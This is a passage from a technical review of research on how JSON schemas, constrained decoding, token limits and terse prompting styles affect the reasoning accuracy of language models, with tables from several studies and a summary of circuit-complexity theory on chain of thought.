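Kurt's objection to the grading is weaker. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract final answers and called it a "perfect text parser". Kurt regraded one set of stored free-text responses from Llama. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, Claude in 57% and a more flexible pattern in 61%. Claude therefore undercounted correct free-text answers in this sample, which would make the accuracy loss from JSON look smaller than it was.

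Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B. Structured output scored higher than unstructured output on all three, with 78% versus 77% on GSM8K, 77% versus 73% on Last Letter, and 44% versus 41% on shuffled objects. His Last Letter schema put the reasoning first, limited it to 250 characters, and required an answer of exactly four capital letters. With this schema, the near-total failure in JSON mode disappeared.

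The claim that structure improves performance has much less support. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a 4-point gain is only six questions. The "unstructured" 73% also came from a prompt that asked for JSON without enforcing it, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcement and leaves out any harm from the request itself. And the four-letter rule gives the model information about the answer, as do the validity constraints that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

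Kurt's free-text prompt on Last Letter scored 65% to 66%, but it included a worked example. Tam and colleagues replied on the Hugging Face page for *Let Me Speak Freely?* that Llama scored 78.0% with the same prompt and no example, compared with 57.3% with their original example. Kurt's best structured result was 77%. A reason-first schema can therefore match a good free-text prompt on this task, but neither side showed that the schema beats such a prompt. A later study, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, describes earlier conclusions both for and against structure as one-sided.

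### What a model can compute without written steps

Theory explains why models cannot solve some problems when they must give the answer first. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the whole text in parallel, so a longer question gives each layer more work but does not increase the number of consecutive steps in one pass.

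Theorists compare such a network with a circuit of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates does not grow with the input, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All the gates except NOT can take any number of inputs.

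*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. They replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit, then connect the circuits. The circuits need majority gates because the transformer averages information from many positions in the text.

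A chain of thought removes the limit by feeding the output of each pass into the next, so longer text allows more consecutive stages of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can recognize any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. If it grows polynomially with the input length, suitable transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

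In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each new token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what it wrote.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies these results to constrained decoding. If a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, such as "0" and "1", the longest output has a fixed length, so the model makes at most a fixed number of passes, however long the question is. Joining a fixed number of constant-depth circuits gives another constant-depth circuit, so under this grammar the model can solve only problems in TC⁰.

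Banerjee and colleagues use the example of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer restricted to answering only "0" or "1" can answer every such question correctly, while one that writes enough steps first can. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a grammar can remove this limitation by allowing reasoning before the answer, which is the idea behind their decoding method, CRANE. The impossibility result depends on the unproved conjecture that NL is larger than TC⁰. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still unknown as of August 2026 whether TC⁰ differs even from the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which is thought to be much larger.

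### Applying the theorem to a real schema

The theorem directly covers a schema whose only field is true or false, or a choice from a fixed list, but not one with a text field of unlimited length, which allows infinitely many outputs. The underlying argument still applies if the text field comes after a true-or-false answer, because the model must produce that answer within a fixed number of tokens.

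A schema that allows only a finite set of outputs can still leave enough room to reason in practice. Kurt's schema for Last Letter allowed at most 250 characters of reasoning, so the theorem covers it, yet 250 characters are plenty for four names. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit. It implies that a given model will fail on some large enough network of links. It does not establish how large that network must be, or how often the model will fail on the questions a business asks.

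It also doesn't explain the scores in Tam and colleagues' study. Joining the last letters of four names, adding whole numbers and multiplying them are all well within TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do these tasks without writing any steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.8% score reflects what that model had learned to do in a few passes. The theory's limits apply to arithmetic when calculations are nested and grow longer. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) shows, under another standard conjecture, that answering such problems directly would require a prohibitively large network.

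Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the proofs behind their positive results establish what some transformer could do with intermediate steps, and do not imply that training will produce a model that uses them well. The theorem also does not limit a reasoning trace outside the schema.

Banerjee and colleagues' experiments show that the loss can be small when the answer itself includes the working. They gave nine models grade-school problems with variables in place of numbers, so the correct answer was a formula. When a grammar allowed only the formula, accuracy was on average 3 points lower than when the models reasoned in free text first, with losses ranging from 0 to 8 points. Between 5% and 18% of the free-text formulas had syntax errors, so the loss in reasoning may be somewhat larger. The grammar itself did no harm on average, since the same models scored about 1 point lower with neither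 a grammar nor a prompt to reason. A formula such as "regular pay plus overtime hours times overtime rate" sets out the steps of the solution and leaves no arithmetic to do, whereas a field that accepts only a final number has no room for those steps.

### Production interfaces on harder problems

The interface a developer chooses can determine whether the model has space to reason. Fan compared four common options by giving GPT-4o-mini 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH collection:

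| Interface | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain of thought | 60 | 752 |
| API JSON mode | 51 | 436 |
| Detailed JSON instruction | 34 | 852 |
| Forced function calling | 10 | 328 |

JSON mode required valid JSON but no particular fields, so the model could choose where to put its reasoning. The 9-point loss in JSON mode is not statistically significant in a test of this size (p = 0.12). The detailed instruction left room for reasoning but surrounded it with many required fields.

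Forced function calling makes the model respond by calling a specified function. In Fan's test, GPT-4o-mini wrote no text before the call, so any reasoning it did had to fit into the function's arguments. Fan attributes the 10% score to this constraint. But a number alone needs far fewer than 328 tokens, so the arguments also contained other text, and the score does not purely measure answering without written steps.

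Function calls do not lower accuracy when the model can write before the call. When calling the function was optional, GPT-4o-mini called it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The larger GPT-4o wrote text alongside its call on 70 problems and also scored 57%, compared with 56% in free form.

Fan also tested an answer-only JSON schema, this time by describing it in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. Adding a single reasoning field, which lengthened the schema from 73 characters to 117, raised accuracy to 58.7%. The answer-only schema had much less effect on the other three models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 59.0% to 53.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 86.0% to 89.7%.

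GPT-4o-mini solved more than half of these problems, while GPT-4o solved 17%. GPT-4o probably followed the instruction and wrote only the answer, while the smaller model worked through the problem before writing the JSON. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to have scored so much higher without writing out its reasoning. The decoder did not block this reasoning, but a mask enforcing the same schema from the first token would have, and GPT-4o-mini's score might then have fallen much further.

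## Reasoning inside a required format

A schema with a reasoning field before the answer field lets the model reason before it answers, but the model must write that reasoning inside the format, as a JSON string or between XML tags. In 2026, two studies measured how this affects Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics. One found a small gain and the other a loss of 36 points. Most of that difference comes from the studies' very different schemas and token limits.

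### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues ran the broader study, with six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones. All ten answered questions in free form and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had a field for reasoning followed by one for the answer. Thinking modes were off, so the models had no separate trace to work in. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house).

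The prompt contained the format's grammar, two worked examples, or both. Lee and colleagues ran each prompt with and without a mask at the decoder, except that masking was available only for JSON on Claude and Grok. The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks in percent and average losses in percentage points, with negative losses marking gains.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Cost of request | Cost of request and mask |
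|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each of the 144 combinations of open-weight model, benchmark, format and decoding mode. Accuracy was significantly lower than in free form in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would produce three or four significant results in each direction, so chance alone can't explain the 72 losses.

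Most of the significant losses were on MATH-500 (40 of 48 combinations) and ZebraLogic (26 of 48). GPQA had only 6, but this is weak evidence that format constraints don't reduce accuracy on science questions, because GPQA is less than half the size of the other two benchmarks and Qwen3-32B lost 3.7 to 7.4 points on it in every format, even without a mask.

The average losses of 3.9 points from the request and 1.6 from the mask were measured with prompts that included both the grammar and the examples. With these prompts, there were 39 cases where a model lost or gained significantly on a benchmark in some format, and in 36 of them the effect was already present without the mask. This is the main evidence against Verma's view that the decoder causes most of the loss.

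Masking has a larger effect in JSON, the most common case, than the averages suggest. On MATH-500, it roughly doubled the accuracy loss in JSON for three models: from 6.8 points to 12.7 for Qwen3-32B, from 9.1 to 15.6 for Qwen3-8B, and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3. The two OLMo models and Nemotron showed smaller changes, and two of those three did slightly better with the mask.

Better instructions did not reliably help. Qwen3-32B lost 6.4 points on MATH-500 when the prompt showed the JSON schema, 8.8 when it showed examples, and 5.3 when it showed both. Nemotron's results were erratic. In XML, it lost 1.4 points with the grammar and 44.9 with the examples, but gained 3.7 with both. The average for the three prompts is a loss of 14.2 points, but none of the individual results is close to that.

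Three of the four commercial models became slightly more accurate when asked for a format. The exception was gpt-5-nano. Its successor, gpt-5.4-nano, lost accuracy only when a mask enforced a format other than JSON. So a format does not have to reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models keep their accuracy because of training on structured output, other training or scale. Four models are also too few to represent commercial systems.

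### Heavier schemas

Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a detailed JSON schema that required much more than a two-field schema for the working and the answer. On GSM8K, where all four models scored at least 90% in free form, the detailed schema changed accuracy by no more than 4 points. On 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the effects were much larger for every model except Sonnet.

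The detailed schema, which Fan compared with a prose control, is 1,774 characters long. Before the first calculation, the model must restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the operations in order and name likely mistakes. Each step then needs seven fields, including its inputs, its unit and a check of the result. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% in free form and 34.3% in this format, a loss of 28 points. When the prompt asked for the same contents in ordinary prose, it scored 53.7%. The extra demands therefore account for about 9 points of the loss and the JSON format for about 19.

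GPT-4o-mini's results are the clearest evidence in Fan's study that a heavy format can lower accuracy without truncation. The model lost 28 points in XML even though it never reached the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score by only 2 points. Sonnet scored 89.3% in free form, 89.0% in detailed prose and 88.7% in JSON.

Fan then varied the weight of the schema on the same 100 problems. The light schema had one reasoning field and an answer. The medium one asked for an approach and a list of steps, and the heavy one was the detailed schema. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

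| Model | Free form | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

No model lost more than a point under the light schema, and three gained. The losses grew as the schema became heavier, though Fan acknowledges that prompt length, number of fields and nesting all increased together. The medium and heavy schemas also required each step to result in a number, which suits arithmetic but not steps that rearrange an equation.

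Sonnet's apparent immunity to the heavy schema in the table may depend on when the model was tested. When Fan later repeated the heavy condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in free form and under the lighter schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model and kept the original figure. But if that change affected only the heavy schema, the schema still lowered the newer service's score by about 30 points.

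The samples are also small. Fan's confidence intervals for MATH come from three runs on the same 100 problems, so they reflect randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of problems. Most of the other results come from a single run. Losses of 20 or 30 points are too large for this to matter much, but differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be noise.

This uncertainty matters most for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study. It lost 5.3 points on AIME and 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where it missed 17 questions it had solved in free form and solved 9 it had missed. Both losses were inconclusive. Combining the two gives a p-value of 0.024, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the results. On 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Opus missed 41 problems in JSON that it had solved in free form and solved 40 that it had missed.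 Including these problems raises the p-value to 0.17.

Fan discounts this last test because Opus solved only 28.8% of the problems in free form, too few, in Fan's view, for a format effect to show. But that was 144 correct answers, so a drop in accuracy could still have shown. Together, the three tests are compatible with either a small loss of accuracy for Opus or no loss.

### Why the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ

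Fan and Lee and colleagues agree closely about Haiku once the conditions are similar. The table shows its accuracy on mathematics problems, in percent, with JSON requested in the prompt and no mask:

| Study | Schema | Token limit | Free form | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two fields | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| Fan | Two fields | Standard | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Fan | Heavy | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
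| Fan | Heavy | 4,096 | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Fan | Heavy | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 |

With a two-field schema, Haiku did slightly better in JSON in both studies, even though Fan tested only the hardest problems. With the heavy schema and the same length limit that Lee and colleagues used, its accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The rest of the 36-point loss appeared only when Fan lowered the limit and the software cut off more responses.

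A low token limit is especially likely to cut Haiku off because it writes at length. On 77 problems that both Claude models solved in free form, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used 94. Under the heavy schema, the 2,048-token limit cut off 49 of Haiku's responses, and 45 of those were wrong. Haiku made about 47 errors in total, so almost all of them came from unfinished responses. Fan's scoring program takes the last number in the text when it cannot read the JSON, so it would often have graded an unfinished response on an intermediate result.

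This also casts doubt on part of Fan's error analysis. Of 35 problems that Haiku solved in free form but missed in JSON, Fan classified 20 as omitted reasoning and suggested that the model had stopped its derivation early to fill in the remaining fields. The limit cut off so many responses that it probably ended most of these derivations.

The heavy schema's extra demands, rather than JSON, could account for all of the remaining 4.7-point loss, because Haiku scored even lower, at 80.7%, with the prose control.

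### Small models

Ray tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, where developers often need structured output to control other software. Each of the three models, which had 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, answered 1,000 simple generated problems in five categories, including two-step arithmetic, object tracking and true-or-false logic. The main comparison was between requesting JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that contained only the answer.

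Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The schema left no room for reasoning steps, and the baseline was already in JSON, so the 8.7-point loss does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from free text to a required format. The models also scored almost zero in two of the five categories with or without the schema, which reduces the average loss.

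When the arithmetic prompt asked for JSON, 33.0% of outputs were valid and 32.2% contained the right answer, but only 3.3% were both valid and right. Valid outputs were therefore right about 10% of the time, and invalid ones about 43%. When the schema made every output valid, accuracy fell to 5.3%. One likely reason is that the models often got the sum right by writing out steps that the format did not allow.

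On these arithmetic problems, disobeying the format was associated with higher accuracy, but Lee and colleagues concluded that valid and invalid outputs lose the same amount of accuracy. The results may differ because Lee's formats had a field for reasoning. Ray also ran a smaller test of four models with 100 problems each. Accuracy was 31.5% with JSON requested in the prompt, 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema, and 36.5% with an enforced schema that included a short rationale.

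Accuracy also fell in a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 39.0% to 23.7% under the answer-only schema. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate, because it did so badly when the prompt merely asked for JSON. For the three smallest models, outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. This is more worrying for a developer than the lost accuracy, because a program that checks only the format would accept all of them.

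Schemas can also give a model information it needs, such as a list of the functions it may call. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), limiting small models to the names of available tools can raise their accuracy considerably. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, where an output must satisfy the constraint to be correct.

### A study that found almost no effect

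In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that structured output had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They gave the model eight tasks, from school mathematics to finding compilation errors in code, and asked for answers in free text or in a data format (JSON, XML or YAML). Each data format had a reasoning field and an answer field. To check that the results did not depend on one prompt, they also told the model to approach the problems as a chef, detective, judge or artist.

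The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. The format had a detectable effect in two pairs at the 5% level and in three at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. One effect was an improvement, with YAML raising accuracy on joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

However, GPT-4o already scored between 94% and 99% in free form on three of the tasks, so these were too easy to show how a format affects it near its limits. Another task, on computer network management, had only 40 questions. JSON raised accuracy on it from 25% to 33%, which Yuan and colleagues counted as no effect. Their results fit Fan's finding that accuracy drops little with light schemas and easy problems, but they don't show what happens on hard problems.

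Some other models in the same study were less robust. On a task of tracking seven objects as people swap them, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.5% in free form to 85.9% in JSON, while o3, a reasoning model, scored 100% in all three structured formats. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.6% in free form, 58.6% in JSON and 83.3% in XML. Invalid outputs explain little of the JSON loss, because accuracy among valid outputs was still only 60.3%.

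When Verma worded the request for JSON differently, the same Llama model lost only 3.4 points on GSM8K, so the model and the format alone don't explain the 25-point loss.

### Where structure raises accuracy

The largest gains in Lee and colleagues' study were on ZebraLogic. Without a mask, gpt-5.4-nano improved by 7.4 to 13.5 points depending on the format, and Grok 4.1 Fast by 1.1 to 11.9. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles that it solved only in a structured format. In free form, the models had usually reached the wrong conclusion about the puzzle itself, so the gains were not an artifact of grading. Lee and colleagues suggest that the template led the models to apply the clues more carefully.

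They describe these gains as specific to ZebraLogic, but in their own figures Grok also gained between 1.4 and 5.6 points on MATH-500 in all four formats.

Several open-weight models gained accuracy from a required format because they did badly in free form. Nemotron tended to start a ZebraLogic puzzle by filling in a table before working through the clues, then built on its mistakes. A JSON reasoning field led it to work through the clues in order, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its free-form responses, and a required reasoning field prevented this. When Lee and colleagues excluded those guesses, three of OLMo's four gains disappeared.

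The same instruction can help on one task and hurt accuracy badly on another. The XML prompt that contained only examples lowered Nemotron's MATH-500 score by 44.9 points but raised its ZebraLogic score by 20.5. The median length of its ZebraLogic answers was 160 tokens in free form and over 2,000 in XML.

Structure can also help by giving the model a better record to work from. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) used the Corr2Cause test, which lists correlations among several variables and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. The claim is true only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the correlations. Models that reason in prose tend to lose track of some of these diagrams.

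Sun and colleagues had the model record its analysis in a schema, with separate fields for which variables are connected and which arrows are certain. In a second turn, the model checked the claim against this record. Qwen3.5-27B's F1 score, which combines the share of true claims it found with the share of its "yes" answers that were right, rose from 77.5 to 86.5. Accuracy rose less, from 93.6% to 95.8%, because most of the claims are false.

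To test whether the extra turn alone was responsible, Sun and colleagues had the model write the same analysis in prose and then answer. The F1 score was 67.6, compared with 73.0 for answering in one turn and 86.4 with the schema. They also hid the original question data and replaced the recorded diagram with one that implied the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in 90% of cases, which shows it was using the diagram.

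The gains were only 2 to 3 points for two models that already did well, and a similar method failed on questions about family relationships. The schema applied only to the recorded analysis, leaving any earlier thinking unconstrained. The study therefore shows that a well-chosen record can help, but it provides little evidence on whether reasoning inside JSON reduces accuracy.

Fan also found that the effect depended on the subject. The detailed JSON format raised Haiku's accuracy on law questions by 15 points, apparently because it made the model consider each option in turn. Accuracy fell by 13 points on physics questions, which need a continuous derivation. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions.

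### Why a format can cost accuracy

Fan proposes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's capacity. A model writing JSON must keep track of brackets, field order, data types and quotation marks, which would leave less capacity for the problem. If so, models near their limits would lose a lot of accuracy, and models with capacity to spare would lose none. In a statistical analysis of 16 model-benchmark combinations, Fan found larger losses where the model scored lower on the other hard benchmarks when answering in free form.

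The analysis covers only four models, which differ in many ways besides ability. Haiku and Sonnet had nearly the same free-form accuracy on the hardest MATH problems, yet only Haiku lost accuracy in Fan's main experiment. Fan concludes that Sonnet has more spare capacity because it solves problems in fewer tokens. But the token limit is a simpler explanation for most of Haiku's loss, since a model that writes less is less likely to reach the limit.

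Lee and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Asking for structure on MATH-500 lowered accuracy, averaged over the four formats, by 4.5 points for OLMo 3 7B, 4.3 for OLMo 3.1 32B, and 6.5 for SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters. If formatting used up a fixed amount of capacity, the smaller models should have lost far more than the largest one. GPT-4o-mini lost less than a point under Fan's light schema, although it solved only 59% of the problems in free form.

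A second explanation is that formats make models write out less of their reasoning. Across about 110,000 pairs of answers, Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-form response to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. When the free-form answer was correct, the structured answer was least likely to be wrong if the two responses had similar lengths. It was wrong more than 40% of the time if the structured response was much shorter or much longer.

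The pattern does not prove that shortening causes errors, because problem difficulty could explain some of it. Models tend to give long answers of variable length to hard problems, and they are also less consistent on them. Two free-form runs might therefore show some of the same pattern, and comparing them would show how much comes from difficulty. Still, other evidence suggests that leaving out working hurts accuracy. Nemotron solved more puzzles with its longer XML responses, and Ray's small models did better when the schema had room for a rationale.

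Total length is a poor measure of how much reasoning a response contains. In Fan's comparison of interfaces, GPT-4o-mini wrote more tokens under the heavy schema than in free form but scored 26 points lower. Many of those tokens were field names, restatements and checks. A format can displace useful steps even when it makes the response longer.

The remaining explanation is that models were trained on reasoning mostly in ordinary text and reason less well in an unfamiliar format. JSON changes the text of the reasoning, because a line break inside a string must be written as `\n` and every backslash in mathematical notation must be doubled. Unfamiliarity would explain why one model can lose 25 points in JSON and almost nothing in XML. A general shortage of capacity would not explain that difference.

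It would also explain why small changes in wording have large effects. Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on joining the last letters of words, using several prompts and random seeds. Average accuracy was 85.9% in free text, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and 77% in JSON with a reasoning field, with a standard deviation of 27 points. With a spread that large, accuracy in JSON must have been very low for some combinations of prompt and seed and high for others.

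Writing tasks provide further support because they do not depend on storing intermediate results. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write in LaTeX instead of free form, its writing quality score, graded by a language model, fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. With the LaTeX commands removed, the score was still 10.1 points below free form, so most of the loss was in the prose.

The unfamiliarity and lost-working explanations are compatible, since a model trained on few long derivations in JSON may write short ones in that format. Together they fit the evidence better than competition for capacity does, although all three could contribute to GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy under the heavy schema. Accuracy mostly recovers when a model reasons before formatting, but all three explanations predict this. A more decisive test would be to train an open-weight model on long derivations in JSON without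 changing its size. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, this training should reduce the accuracy loss.

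## Asking for fewer tokens or cutting the reasoning off

Required formats often shorten a model's reasoning as a side effect, but developers also shorten it on purpose. They can do this in training, through effort settings and length penalties, or while the model is running, by telling it to be brief, stating a token budget in the prompt, or stopping the reasoning at a fixed limit.

A model told to be brief tends to drop restatements and explanations, but it may also skip a step that the answer depends on. A model given a token budget often misses or ignores it. A hard stop always enforces the limit, but it may cut the reasoning off before the model has found an answer.

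Asking for fewer tokens or cutting the reasoning off need not reduce accuracy if the trace contains enough unnecessary steps. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) split reasoning traces into steps and recorded where the correct answer first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the samples contained a significant number of unnecessary steps.

### Caveman prompts on recent models

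In 2026, a prompt that makes models write like cavemen became popular among programmers because it was supposed to cut token use by 65%. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested this style in *CAVEWOMAN* on eight models and five benchmarks, including GSM8K and several sets of multiple-choice questions. The baseline prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. Under the mildest restriction, which they call telegraphic, the model was told to leave out articles, prepositions, conjunctions and modal verbs. Stricter levels allowed only nouns, verbs and numbers, then only nouns and numbers.

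Answering in a telegraphic style cut the cost of running GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly while its cost halved. On multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed about the same even when answers had to be much terser.

These benchmarks have short answers, and many of the questions need little working, so they are a weak test of whether terse reasoning fails on hard problems. The token limits, 400 for ordinary responses and 300 for telegraphic ones, also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a long solution is more likely to be cut off before the final answer. On science and mathematics questions, the small model Gemma 4 E4B seemed to gain 35.3 points from telegraphic writing, but the grading program could find an answer in only 49% of its ordinary responses, compared with 88% of its telegraphic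 ones. Adeyemi and colleagues rightly discount this gain. The same problem, on a smaller scale, could hide real losses in accuracy from telegraphic writing in other results.

The instruction also has less effect on a model that reasons in a hidden trace. Adeyemi and colleagues found that it reduced the cost of GPT-5.4 on only two of the five benchmarks, because hidden reasoning made up most of the bill. (Their appendix lists the model they call GPT-5.4 as a GPT-5 version from August 2025.) If the trace stays long, stable accuracy shows only that the model can shorten its visible response without losing accuracy.

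Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, ran the original caveman prompt on harder tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on real software bugs as an agent, reading files, editing code and running tests over many turns. Of the 92 tasks it completed both with and without the prompt, it solved 86 without it and 83 with it. It solved 79 both times, so the prompt lost 7 tasks and gained 4. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of almost 4.

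The prompt reduced output by 14%, far less than the promised 65%. Only 13% of the agent's normal output was prose, and the rest was code and commands that it could not abbreviate. If Cavaglione's percentages apply to tokens, prose fell by about 800 tokens per task and everything else by about 1,300, which suggests that most of the saving came from the agent taking fewer or shorter actions. Cavaglione instead concludes that the prompt saved about as much as it could by shortening prose.

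That saving was unreliable, since the caveman prompt increased token use on a third of the tasks. In the worst case, the agent made 69 tool calls instead of 24 and edited a second file unnecessarily, although it still solved the task.

### Shorthand without examples

In early tests, asking for brevity made little difference to accuracy on most questions but could reduce it in mathematics. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They added "Be concise" to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and replaced its worked example with a shorter one. Responses became 49% shorter on average, with no significant overall change in accuracy. On the two mathematics exams, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by a statistically significant 27.69% (Renze and Guven do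 not specify whether this figure is relative or in percentage points). GPT-4 had no significant loss on any exam.

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to write their reasoning more like a person's rough notes, with at most five words per step. For a problem in which Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left, the whole chain of thought is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". The prompt did not limit the number of steps, and nothing enforced the five-word limit. The main tests included worked examples that Xu and colleagues wrote in this style.

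They describe the method as matching or surpassing an ordinary chain of thought. This holds for tracking coin flips and for judging whether statements about sports are plausible, but not for GSM8K:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Draft accuracy (%) | Ordinary tokens | Draft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 95.4 | 91.1 | 205 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 95.8 | 91.4 | 190 | 40 |
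| GPT-4o, no examples | 94.8 | 84.4 | 278 | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 90.4 | 65.5 | 249 | 74 |
| Zoom SLM 2.3B | 77.7 | 50.9 | 129 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7 | 52.5 | 195 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.1 | 43.1 | 236 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.5 | 24.2 | 141 | 75 |

With examples, the two large models lost a little over 4 points and used about 80% fewer tokens. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25 points and scored only 3.6 points higher than when it answered directly. The small models lost between 8 and 27 points.

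Claude's shorthand was longer without examples than with them, yet its accuracy was much lower, so the problem was the content of its notes rather than their length. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few notes in this style, so the models needed examples to learn what a useful note looks like. That would support the explanation that models lose accuracy in JSON because of unfamiliarity.

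### Stating a number of tokens

A token budget is more specific than an instruction to "be concise", but a model does not reliably keep count of its tokens. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to add up the hours of a week's after-work activities. It used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. They call this effect token elasticity: a limit that is far too low can produce a longer response than a moderate one, because the model disregards it.

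Their method, TALE, therefore sets a separate budget for each question. The model first estimates how many tokens it needs, and the software puts that number into a second prompt that asks for the solution. MathBench is a set of mathematics questions grouped by school level:

| Task and model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | TALE accuracy (%) | Ordinary tokens | TALE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 84.5 | 318 | 77 |
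| MathBench middle school, GPT-4o-mini | 84.7 | 79.3 | 554 | 238 |
| MathBench high school, GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 80.0 | 653 | 255 |
| MathBench college, GPT-4o-mini | 78.0 | 70.0 | 676 | 260 |
| MathBench college, GPT-4o | 84.0 | 80.0 | 602 | 182 |
| MathBench college, Yi-Lightning | 79.3 | 76.7 | 998 | 374 |
| MathBench college, o3-mini | 97.3 | 96.7 | 1,164 | 678 |

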